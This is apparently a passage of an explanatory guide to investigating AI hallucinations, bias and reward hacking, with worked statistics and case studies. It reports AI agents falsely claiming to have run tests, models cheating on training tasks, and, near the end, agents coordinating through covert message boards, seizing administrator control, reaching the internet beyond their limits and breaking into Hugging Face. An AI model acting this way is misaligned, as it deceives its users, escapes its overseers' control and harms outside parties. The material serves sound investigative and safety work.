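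This arrangement fails when a model recognises a name but lacks the fact the user wants. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose name may be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even if the model lacks the information to answer. The model then produces a plausible answer.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) found similar features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and tested them by changing them directly. The later Gemma experiment repeated this kind of test in Arabic. The model sometimes placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, but changing the features still affected its answers. Recognising a name is therefore separate from having the right facts about it.

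These small models may differ from the latest large ones, and investigators can rarely look inside a commercial model. They can still test the explanation by repeating the question with an invented name in place of the familiar one. If the model answers confidently about the real person but declines to answer about the invented one, recognition of the name probably contributed to the hallucination.

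### Hallucination rates in 2026

Benchmarks define hallucination differently, so their rates are not comparable. Elite Content Marketer's *ai hallucination statistics*, a marketing site's compilation, relays three examples:

- Vectara, an AI company, tests whether a model's summary stays faithful to the document it summarises. In May 2026 the failure rate ranged from 1.8 to 24.2 per cent, depending on the model.
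- NewsGuard, which rates news sites, tests whether chatbots give false claims about the news. The rate was 28.79 per cent in January 2026, down from 35 per cent in August 2025.
- Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 was 11 per cent more accurate than Claude Opus 4.8 but had a 6 per cent higher hallucination rate.

A chatbot that repeats a false claim from a web page fails NewsGuard's test but could pass Vectara's, because its source supports the claim.

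Accuracy and hallucination can rise together if a model answers more questions. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 50 right, while another answers 80 and gets 62 right. The second is more accurate over the whole test, but it gives 18 false answers instead of 10. The compilation does not establish that this happened with Opus 5, but the example shows why a deployer should check how often a model declines to answer as well as how often it is right.

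An investigator has to examine a particular answer to establish whether it was a hallucination. None of these rates gives the probability that it was.

### Finding the fault in a system with retrieval

Retrieval reduces hallucinations without eliminating them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research from 2025 by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 per cent in legal research tools that used retrieval. The retrieved documents also give investigators a way to find where an error entered:

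1. Split the answer into separate claims, each of which is either true or false.
2. Check each claim against the facts on the date of the answer.
3. For each false claim, search the snapshot of the retrieval store for a passage with the right information.
4. Check whether the search returned that passage.
5. Check whether the passage reached the assembled context complete.
6. If it did, replay the request to find out whether the model ignored it.

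Suppose an online shop's assistant writes: "You can return the kettle within 60 days. We pay the postage. Your refund will arrive within five days." The first two claims are false, because the shop allows 30 days for returns and makes customers pay the postage. It does send refunds within five days.

The investigator finds an old returns policy in the context that says 60 days, so the model repeated its source. For the second claim, the search had returned the correct postage rule, but the scaffold cut it off to save space. Nothing else in the context mentioned postage, so the model made that claim up. An investigator who judged the answer only as a whole would have missed one of these faults.

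| What the investigator finds | Where the fault lies | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| The store has no correct passage | Documents | Add or update the document |
| The store has it, but the search did not return it | Search | Change the index or the search query |
| The search returned it, but the context lacks part or all of it | Scaffold | Change how the scaffold selects and shortens text |
| The context contains it, but the answer contradicts it | Model, or another passage that conflicts with it | Remove the conflicting text, or change the prompt or model |

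This table separates failures by whether the text given to the model contained enough information to answer the question, which *Sufficient Context* (2024) calls sufficient context. If it did, the investigator looks for the reason the model did not use that information. If it did not, the investigator has to explain both why the information was missing and why the model answered anyway. Kalai and colleagues point out that adding retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing useful.

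Restoring the missing postage rule and rerunning the model can confirm the diagnosis. If the false claim appears in 40 of 50 runs without the rule and 2 of 50 with it, the missing text was the main cause, though the model sometimes fails to apply the rule even when it is present.

Teams often use another language model to split answers into claims and check them, because people do this slowly. The checking model can also be wrong. Kalai and colleagues warn that benchmarks graded by language models may sometimes mark a confident bluff as correct. A person should therefore check a sample of the checking model's verdicts, including claims it marked as supported.

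### Semantic entropy

An investigator who has no document to check an answer against can ask the model the same question several times and see whether the meaning of its answer changes. A model with no stable answer tends to give a different one each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed this method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to detect confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary.

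*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes the procedure. The investigator samples several answers, and a second program groups the ones that mean the same thing, so that "5 March" and "the fifth of March" count as one answer. The entropy of the groups is

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers in group c, and the sum covers all the groups. Suppose a museum assistant is asked ten times when the museum opened. Six answers give 1931, three give 1934 and one gives 1929. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

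According to the same review, semantic entropy detected errors more reliably than measures based on individual token probabilities, for both short questions and longer texts. The method needs no retraining and works with different models. An operator can use it to hold back uncertain answers and to investigate old ones.

Entropy cannot detect an error that a model repeats consistently. The three wrong birthdays given for Kalai had an entropy of 1.10, the highest possible for three answers. The ten wrong counts of the letter D fell into two groups, so their entropy was at most 0.69, and it would have been 0 if the model had answered "2" every time. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* makes the same point about explanations, which can be statistically confident and still invalid.

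Once an investigator knows that an answer is false, the entropy across repeated answers to the same question can help with diagnosis. High entropy suggests that the model was guessing, while low entropy suggests a stable cause, such as an outdated document in the context, a falsehood in the training data or a misleading line in the system prompt. Neither result is conclusive. An ambiguous question can produce several different answers that are all correct, and sampling at temperature zero makes answers agree much more often, whether or not they have a sound basis. The investigator therefore has to record the temperatures used in both the test and the incident.

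### False reports of actions

Suppose a coding agent ends a task with the message "I ran the tests and all 42 passed". The investigator looks in the tool trace for a test command, checks that it ran after the agent's last change to the code, and compares the result with the message.

| What the tool trace contains | What it means |
|---|---|
| No test command | The agent reported a run that did not happen |
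| A run that failed or stopped with an error | The report contradicts the recorded result |
| A successful run, followed by more changes to the code | The report is out of date |
| A successful run of only 12 tests | The report overstates what the agent checked |
| A successful run of all 42 tests | The report is accurate, even if the code later fails |

The first row is only as reliable as the trace. If the agent passed the work to a second agent, the test command may be in that agent's trace, so the investigator should look for missing steps before concluding that the tests never ran. In the second row, the investigator also has to check the assembled context, because the scaffold may have cut the failures from a long result before the model received it. The model would then have reported accurately on incomplete information.

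The tool trace can prove that a report was false, but it usually can't show whether the report was a mistake or a deception. A false report is deceptive if the model had information that contradicted it and produced the report in order to mislead. Suppose the test command timed out and the agent reported that the tests passed. The tool trace would be the same whether the agent's reasoning trace contained "the tests passed earlier, so the code is fine", which is a mistake, or "the tests won't run, but the user expects a pass, so I'll report one", which is a plan to deceive.

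A reasoning trace with no such plan does not prove that the report was an honest mistake, but replays can provide more evidence. The investigator might add a sentence to the instructions saying that it is acceptable to report tests that could not run, then repeat the task 50 times with the sentence and 50 times without it. If false reports fall from 20 to one, the pressure to report success was probably a cause. The model was probably able to read the result, since it could evidently report the time-out correctly.

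The false report is reward hacking if the agent made it to gain a higher score, which depends on how its scorer worked. The immediate harm to the user is the same either way. Someone may release untested code because the agent claimed to have tested it.

### What the human reviewers checked

Most of the records for these tests come from the system: the full assembled context, the retrieved passages with their document versions, the sampling settings and the tool trace. If a person approved the output before it caused harm, investigators also need a record of what that person checked, because "reviewed by a lawyer" could mean the lawyer opened every case cited in the brief or only corrected the grammar.

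Errors in references vary, so the type of check matters. Legal Reader reports that the company LawDistrict analysed 3,609 errors in AI-assisted court filings and found that 53 per cent were invented citations, 26 per cent were descriptions that misrepresented a real case, and 20 per cent were false quotations. A reviewer who only confirmed that each case existed would have caught about half of these errors, and would have had to read the decisions to find the rest.

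Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, adds that some AI mistakes are arguments that quietly damage the client's case, which a search of court records may not reveal. A review record should therefore list each claim or citation, the source the reviewer opened, its version and what the reviewer compared. This lets investigators tell whether the reviewer missed an error or was never asked to look for it. The organisation may need to give reviewers more time or training if they missed the error, but it needs to change the procedure if they were never asked to look.

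## Bias: errors fall unequally on groups

A person reviewing outputs one at a time can catch an invented citation but will seldom notice bias. Suppose a recruitment tool rejects a 58-year-old accountant with a good CV. The tool may reject older applicants too often, or it may reject younger accountants with similar CVs just as often. The transcript of this one decision could be identical either way, so an investigator needs many decisions and the age group of each applicant.

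Occasionally one transcript is enough to suspect bias. The system prompt might include an instruction to prefer recent graduates, or the reasoning trace might refer to the applicant's age. The investigator still has to examine other decisions to find out whether this changed any results, and for how many people.

### Testing a gap in selection rates

The selection ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a hiring tool invites 300 of 1,000 younger applicants to interview and 220 of 1,000 older ones, the rates are 30 and 22 per cent and the ratio is 0.73. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has a guideline that the ratio should be at least four-fifths, or 0.8. For example, if 25 per cent of women get job offers and no group has a higher rate, at least 20 per cent of men should get them (Kusner and Loftus, 2020, reprinted in Stoyanovich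 and Wood, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*).

A low ratio can occur by chance, so investigators also calculate

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. If the tool treats the groups alike, z falls outside −1.96 to 1.96 about 5 per cent of the time.

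| | Large sample | Small sample |
|---|---|---|
| Younger applicants invited | 300 of 1,000 | 15 of 50 |
| Older applicants invited | 220 of 1,000 | 11 of 50 |
| Selection ratio | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| z | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for the ratio | 0.63 to 0.85 | 0.37 to 1.44 |

In the large sample, chance alone would produce such a gap about once in 20,000 tests. The gap is almost certainly real, though the true ratio could still be slightly above 0.8. In the small sample, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big more than a third of the time. Those data are compatible with both severe discrimination against older applicants and a preference for them, so they can't establish whether the tool is biased.

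A real gap may still have an innocent explanation. Suppose the 2,000 applicants applied for two jobs, and the tool invited 40 per cent of applicants of any age for one and 15 per cent for the other. If 600 younger and 280 older people applied for the easier job, the tool would invite exactly 300 younger and 220 older people overall, despite treating the age groups equally within each job. Investigators should therefore compare people with similar qualifications who applied for the same job before concluding that the gap is unjustified. They must also check that the qualifications are relevant, because an unnecessary requirement can itself cause the bias.

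### Why equal error rates and calibration conflict

Selection rates don't show whether the decisions were right. For that, investigators need outcomes, and they commonly use two measures.

- **Equal error rates** means that each group has the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the system flags. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom it misses.
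- **Calibration** means that people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whichever group they belong to.

A system usually can't meet both requirements, though each seems basic. Suppose a lender rates 300 urban and 300 rural borrowers as high or low risk and later learns who defaulted.

| | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who defaulted | 150 of 300 (50%) | 120 of 300 (40%) |
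| Defaults among those rated high risk | 120 of 150 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Defaults among those rated low risk | 30 of 150 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| False positive rate | 30 of 150 (20%) | 20 of 180 (11%) |
| False negative rate | 30 of 150 (20%) | 40 of 120 (33%) |

The ratings are calibrated, since "high risk" means an 80 per cent chance of default for both groups. But an urban borrower who would have repaid is nearly twice as likely as a rural one to be rated high risk. If the lender changed the rural ratings so that both error rates were 20 per cent, it would rate 132 rural borrowers high risk. Of these, 96 would default, or 73 per cent, compared with 80 per cent of urban borrowers rated high risk.

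Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why this happens with one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is the base rate (the share of the group with the outcome), and PPV is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR.

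*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores with any number of levels. It compares groups by the average score of people who have the outcome and the average score of people who don't, rather than by error rates. A calibrated score can make both averages equal across groups only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate. Even coming close to all three conditions (calibration and the two equal averages) requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof also applies to scores that people assign by hand.

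This conflict led to a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk rating. The developer, Northpointe, replied that Black and white defendants with a high-risk rating were equally likely to reoffend. Chouldechova confirmed both claims in data on 6,150 defendants, where 51 per cent of Black and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. Raising the cut-off for a high-risk rating from 4 to 7 did not remove the imbalance.

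Base rates also depend on how the outcome is measured. If a tool counts a new arrest as reoffending, heavier policing of one group raises that group's base rate even if both groups behave the same way.

An investigator can therefore find some unfairness in almost any imperfect system when base rates differ between groups. The investigator should choose a measure based on the harm involved. The false positive rate matters most when a false flag leads to a home visit by fraud investigators, and calibration matters most when a doctor uses a score to compare patients. If the organisation chose a fairness measure before release, the investigator should check it but also report the others, since the organisation may have chosen badly.

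### Where bias comes from

| Source | How it produces bias | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The training data contain few people from a group, or an unusual selection of them | Compare the training data with the people the system serves, and accuracy by group |
| Labels | The recorded "right answer" is wrong more often for one group | Compare the label with an independent measure, or have experts relabel cases without seeing the group |
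| Features | An input reveals group membership or is less reliable for one group | Try to predict the group from the inputs, then retrain without the suspect input |
| Decision threshold | One cut-off produces different errors in different groups | Recalculate the error rates at several cut-offs |
| Human use | Staff follow the system for one group and overrule it for another | Compare overrides between groups at the same score |

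Bias can have several sources at once, and input drift can introduce it after release. Removing race or age from the inputs is not enough to fix it, because other inputs can carry the same information and a distorted label would remain distorted.

### The health algorithm that predicted costs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) traced a large racial disparity in a widely used commercial algorithm to the label it was trained to predict. The researchers had rare access to the algorithm's inputs, objective and scores. US health systems used it to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. At the hospital they studied, patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically, and doctors were asked to consider their patients above the 55th.

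The sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The algorithm predicted medical costs without using race, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so sick Black patients looked healthier than they were. Possible reasons for the lower spending include difficulty reaching care, less trust in doctors and discrimination.

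To test the effect of the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, one to predict total costs, one avoidable costs and one the number of active chronic conditions. They tested the models on the third of the data they had held back. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs and 26.7 per cent when it predicted chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was worse at identifying costly patients, as its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, compared with 16.5 per cent for the total-costs model.

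The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation measures the size of the gap, but the experiment with new labels is a better guide to what a practical repair could achieve.

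Doctors corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the Black share to 29.2 per cent.

Here the misspecified target caused the bias. The algorithm's stated goal was to identify patients with complex health needs, but it was trained to predict cost. However, the care programme was also partly meant to save money, so cost was not an absurd choice. An investigator would have to find out which goal the developer and hospital had recorded beforehand.

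Later research has focused on finding such labels earlier. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the cost label would have passed a conventional validity check, because cost reliably measures how much care people use. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that its method, AEquity, could help choose a less biased label using a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3 per cent of the available data. An organisation may therefore be able to test its labels before building the full system.

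### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam tried harder than most cities to avoid bias but did not succeed. Its model, Smart Check, predicted which welfare applications deserved investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city consulted experts and welfare recipients and left gender, nationality and age out of the model's 15 inputs.

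Amsterdam's welfare fraud algorithm was trained on data from 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of the cases were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation. Both the sampling and the labels could therefore have introduced bias.

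The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts checked the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. The figures for the original model depend heavily on the measure:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
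| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was worse for non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and worse for Dutch applicants, whose flags were more often wrong, on the last. The city decided to equalise wrong flags as a share of all applicants, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

To do this, it reweighted the training data, giving more weight to Western applicants who deserved investigation and non-Western applicants who did not, and less to the opposite cases. The gap on the city's chosen measure nearly disappeared, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. The difference in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants also widened. According to Pulitzer Center, the city had not looked at parenthood.

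In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had and was no better at choosing whom to investigate. The city stopped the pilot in November.

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold, a score of 0.56, was too low for a population in which few applications deserved investigation. That would explain the number of flags, but not why the bias reversed direction. The reweighting may have overcorrected, or the new applicants may have differed from the earlier ones. Chance may also have contributed. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the men, a 22 per cent higher rate for women would give a z-score of only about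 1.8.

The city had also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before they introduce such a system. The caseworkers, too, were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women. When the city abandoned Smart Check, it returned to having caseworkers make these decisions. Finding that a system is biased therefore doesn't show that people would do better, so investigators should run the same tests on the alternative.

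### Paired prompts

Deployers now use language models to sort CVs and answer customers, and these models often give no numerical score to audit. Investigators can test such a model with paired prompts, which are identical except for a name or another sign of group membership. For example, they can send the same CV under two names and compare the decisions. A consistent difference must come from the name, because nothing else changed.

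Suppose an investigator submits 500 CVs twice, once with a name common among men and once with a name common among women:

| Result for the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Invited under both names | 300 |
| Rejected under both names | 150 |
| Invited only under the man's name | 35 |
| Invited only under the woman's name | 15 |

If sampling alone made the two results in a pair differ, the 50 differing pairs should split about evenly. They split 35 to 15, which gives a test statistic of (35 − 15)/√(35 + 15), or about 2.8, so the names very probably affected the decisions.

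The selection rates are 67 and 63 per cent, a ratio of 0.94, which is well within the four-fifths guideline. Comparing two separate groups with those rates would give a z of only 1.3. Pairing can detect a smaller effect because it removes differences between CVs. The investigator should use many names, since one name can also suggest age or class, and should keep the real system prompt, job description and model settings.

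Paired prompts can still miss much of the bias that real applicants face. Kusner and Loftus point out that few aspects of something as complex as ethnicity are as easy to change as a name, so these experiments can underestimate discrimination. If a tool penalises career breaks, a woman who took five years off to raise children will lose out, but swapping the name on her CV will not change the result, because both versions contain the same gap.

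Paired tests also leave out what happens outside the model. Recruiters may ignore its advice for some applicants, and a job advertisement may reach mostly men. A paired test that finds no difference therefore rules out a direct effect of the tested names in the tested settings, but not a disparity in hiring. Investigators need the actual hiring decisions to check for that.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

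A pending American lawsuit shows how hard those decisions can be to obtain and interpret. Derek Mobley, who is Black, disabled and over 40, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says employers using its platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs, in some cases within hours (Infobae, *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. They argue that the tools rely on indirect signs of group membership, such as gaps in employment (Black Enterprise, *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit*, 2026). Workday denies discrimination and says its technology considers only job qualifications.

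The plaintiffs rely on disparate impact, a legal theory that lets them show statistically worse outcomes for a group instead of proving intent. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, from the law firm Duane Morris, notes that a 2025 executive order restricted the EEOC's use of this theory, but private plaintiffs still use it.

Judge Rita Lin let most of the claims proceed on 22 June 2026, and in September the plaintiffs asked her to certify the case as a class action. On 10 November Workday opposed that request and also asked her to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) gives 9 March 2027 as the date of the hearing. The court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone.

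Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features assessed most of the 15,000 people. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. The case involves three features, built by two companies and configured by each employer. Testing each feature at each employer separately may produce samples as small as the 50 applicants in the earlier example, while combining the samples may hide real differences.

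Workday also cites statements in which the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features had no effect, because people who join such a lawsuit have mostly been unsuccessful wherever they applied. A better test would compare selection rates for all applicants at the same employers before and after they switched a feature on.

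### Evidence and privacy

The tests in this section depend on records that many organisations don't keep together:

| Record | Why investigators need it |
|---|---|
| Every decision, including rejections, with its later outcome | To calculate selection and error rates |
| Group membership, or a lawful estimate of it | To compare the groups |
| Definition of the label and instructions to the people who assigned it | To find out whether the system learned the wrong thing |
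| Scores, thresholds and the dates they applied | To separate the model's errors from the choice of cut-off |
| Human overrides and the reasons for them | To find out whether people reduced the disparity or added to it |
| Training data, or a summary by group | To check for missing or unusual groups |

Outcome data is often missing for the people a system may have harmed. An employer never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, so it can calculate a selection ratio but not a false negative rate. One remedy is to have experts assess a random sample of rejected applications without knowing the system's decision.

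Group data may be missing too. If a company has not asked applicants their race or age, it can invite them to volunteer the information, but those who answer may differ from those who don't. It can also estimate group membership from data such as names and addresses, where the law permits.

Errors in those estimates usually make a gap between groups look smaller. Suppose the true selection rates are 30 and 22 per cent in two groups of equal size, and the estimate wrongly assigns a random 20 per cent of each group to the other. The measured rates become 28.4 and 23.6 per cent. The ratio rises from 0.73 to 0.83, enough to pass the four-fifths guideline although nobody's treatment has changed. An investigator should therefore check the estimates against a sample of people whose group is known.

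An organisation may hold the data but not be allowed to share them. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, prevented Amsterdam from giving journalists its records on individual applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the journalists instead sent their code to the city, which ran it on the real data and returned only totals for each group. This protected applicants' privacy, but the journalists had to trust the city's figures. The city also could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results, partly because it could not recreate the original split between training and test data.

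## Reward hacking: the system pursued the score instead of the task

A system that reward hacks often looks successful in its developer's records because its score rises while the quality of its work stays the same or falls. People then rely on work that is worse than the score suggests. The system can also do damage while pursuing a high score. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to pass a test.

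### When the score rises and the work gets worse

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A policy, written π, is a way of choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward it earns on average. Two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In reward hacking, a system changes its policy from π to π′ in a way that raises the proxy score, J₁, but lowers performance on the true objective, J₂.

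One example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner, but the robot's score counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2, so the score ranks the worse result higher. If the score counts both the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks a worse result higher, even though it leaves out the kitchen.

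Safe proxies of this kind are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot may also choose at random between actions, every proxy is hackable unless it is constant or ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does. Since almost any score could reward bad behaviour, showing that a particular score could have done so is weak evidence that reward hacking occurred. Investigators have to establish that the system found such behaviour and used it.

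*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, looks for a definition that fits realistic cases better. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, a proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true objective under a reference policy. A reasonable proxy is hackable if the policy with the highest proxy score does worse on the true objective than the reference policy.

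The two definitions can give different answers. Suppose a developer trains a coding agent on tests that the agent can see and also checks its work with hidden tests:

| Version of the agent | Passes visible tests | Passes hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 38% |
| After 200 rounds | 62% | 58% |
| After 400 rounds | 81% | 66% |
| After 600 rounds | 97% | 49% |

Between rounds 400 and 600, the score rises while real performance falls, which fits the condition set by Skalse and colleagues. But the last version still does better on the hidden tests than the untrained agent. If the untrained agent is the reference and the last version has the highest possible score, the score is not a hackable proxy by the later definition. Investigators should therefore state which version they compared against.

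The table also follows a pattern that Skalse and colleagues describe from earlier experiments, in which both measures improve at first and then the true reward suddenly collapses. Comparing the two measures early in training therefore can't rule out hacking later.

### The faulty score and the behaviour that exploits it

Misspecification is a design fault that a developer could find by reading the scorer before any system runs. Reward hacking is behaviour that exploits such a fault, so the evidence for it is in the system's actions. In the GPT-4o release, for example, the fault was the weight on user approval, and the model exploited it by flattering users.

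A score can be faulty without any system exploiting it. The grocer's assistant that sent fish by slow post simply followed a bad instruction and had no score to exploit. A system can also exploit a score whose goal is sound. "Make the program pass its tests" is a reasonable goal if the tests are good, but if the developer makes the mistake of letting an agent edit the tests, the agent can reach the goal without repairing the program.

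The two findings require different repairs. Correcting the scorer stops it from rewarding the behaviour in future training, but does not change the weights of a model that has already learned to cheat. That model may exploit another weakness, so the developer may have to retrain it or go back to an earlier version.

### How training strengthens cheating

Reinforcement learning, the kind of training that makes highly scored actions more likely, rewards an undetected cheat as much as honest work. If cheating succeeds with probability c and honest work with probability s, then among the rewarded attempts

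odds of cheating = (odds of cheating among all attempts) × c/s

Suppose an agent cheats in 1 per cent of its attempts and always gets away with it, while its honest attempts succeed 20 per cent of the time. Cheats then make up 4.8 per cent of the rewarded attempts. If each round of training made the agent behave like its rewarded attempts from the round before, that share would reach 20 per cent after two rounds and 86 per cent after four. Real training is more gradual, but it pushes in the same direction. If no honest attempt can succeed, every rewarded attempt is a cheat.

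OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, published in August 2026, describes a clear case from the company's own training records. An agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it broke into where the original was stored and copied it, and the scorer rewarded the copy. OpenAI also found that cheating became more common over the training runs behind the models in the incident. Most of the cheating involved finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. OpenAI notes that developers sometimes want the model to take a shortcut, so it is hard to decide which shortcuts count as cheating.

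Faulty training tasks are common. *Avalon-M1* (2026) records 305 fixes to 114 collections of training environments during one project. Some environments leaked the answers, and one lacked programs that 982 of its tasks needed. Many of these faults became apparent only during training, as more capable agents tried to raise their reward. Because of such fixes, a task may have had several scorers in a single training run, only one of which graded the attempt an investigator is examining.

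Learning to cheat on one task can also change how a model behaves on other tasks. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the core of that experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model. They trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, using a system prompt that hinted at ways to cheat. They then gave each trained model an average score for misaligned behaviour, based on conversations with an automated auditor and two workplace scenarios, including one where the model could frame a colleague for breaking the law.

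Misalignment rose when the models began to cheat. It did not rise in runs where the models never learned to cheat, and training in a repaired version of the environment also produced less misalignment. This control separates the effect of cheating from the effect of extra training. The experiment doesn't show how often models discover cheats without help, because the prompt gave them hints. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as both auditor and judge, so the scores depend on one model's judgement.

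The instructions during training made a large difference to misalignment. When the prompt described cheating as acceptable in that setting, the models still cheated but scored about the same for misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues had also found this, but a 2026 replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit. Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model the same message before training, through about 56,000 artificial documents. The model came to describe cheating favourably when questioned, but its misalignment scores after training were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. A model's answers about cheating are therefore a poor predictor of how training will affect it.

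*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, uses the term "portable proxy optimization" for this carry-over, in which the model keeps pursuing the available score even as the particular trick changes. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains why this is hard to see in ordinary use: a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves identically to one that pursues the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the right thing. To distinguish them, the researchers changed what models believed the grader rewarded and checked whether their behaviour followed. They found that training on reward hacks made models more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences, although the documents used to change the models' beliefs never mentioned those hacks. The researchers think the method could give an early warning during training but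 have not yet validated it for that.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it includes in the models it offers customers. An unreleased research model, trained to be highly persistent, caused most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

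The attack lasted three days, but the causes go back to May:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Some training tasks depend on files that agents cannot reach. Agents begin leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplies software packages. |
| 26 May | By now agents have reached the internet through the server. Around this time an internal team notices both the notes and the forbidden access. |
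| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents are using the server as a message board. On-call staff advise that the run does not have to stop. |
| 5 July | The server has failed overnight. Responders find that agents had gained administrator control, take it offline and begin blocking the routes the agents used. |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. A day later agents set up a new message board. |
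| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown intruder. |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation, which connects the agents to Hugging Face the next day. |

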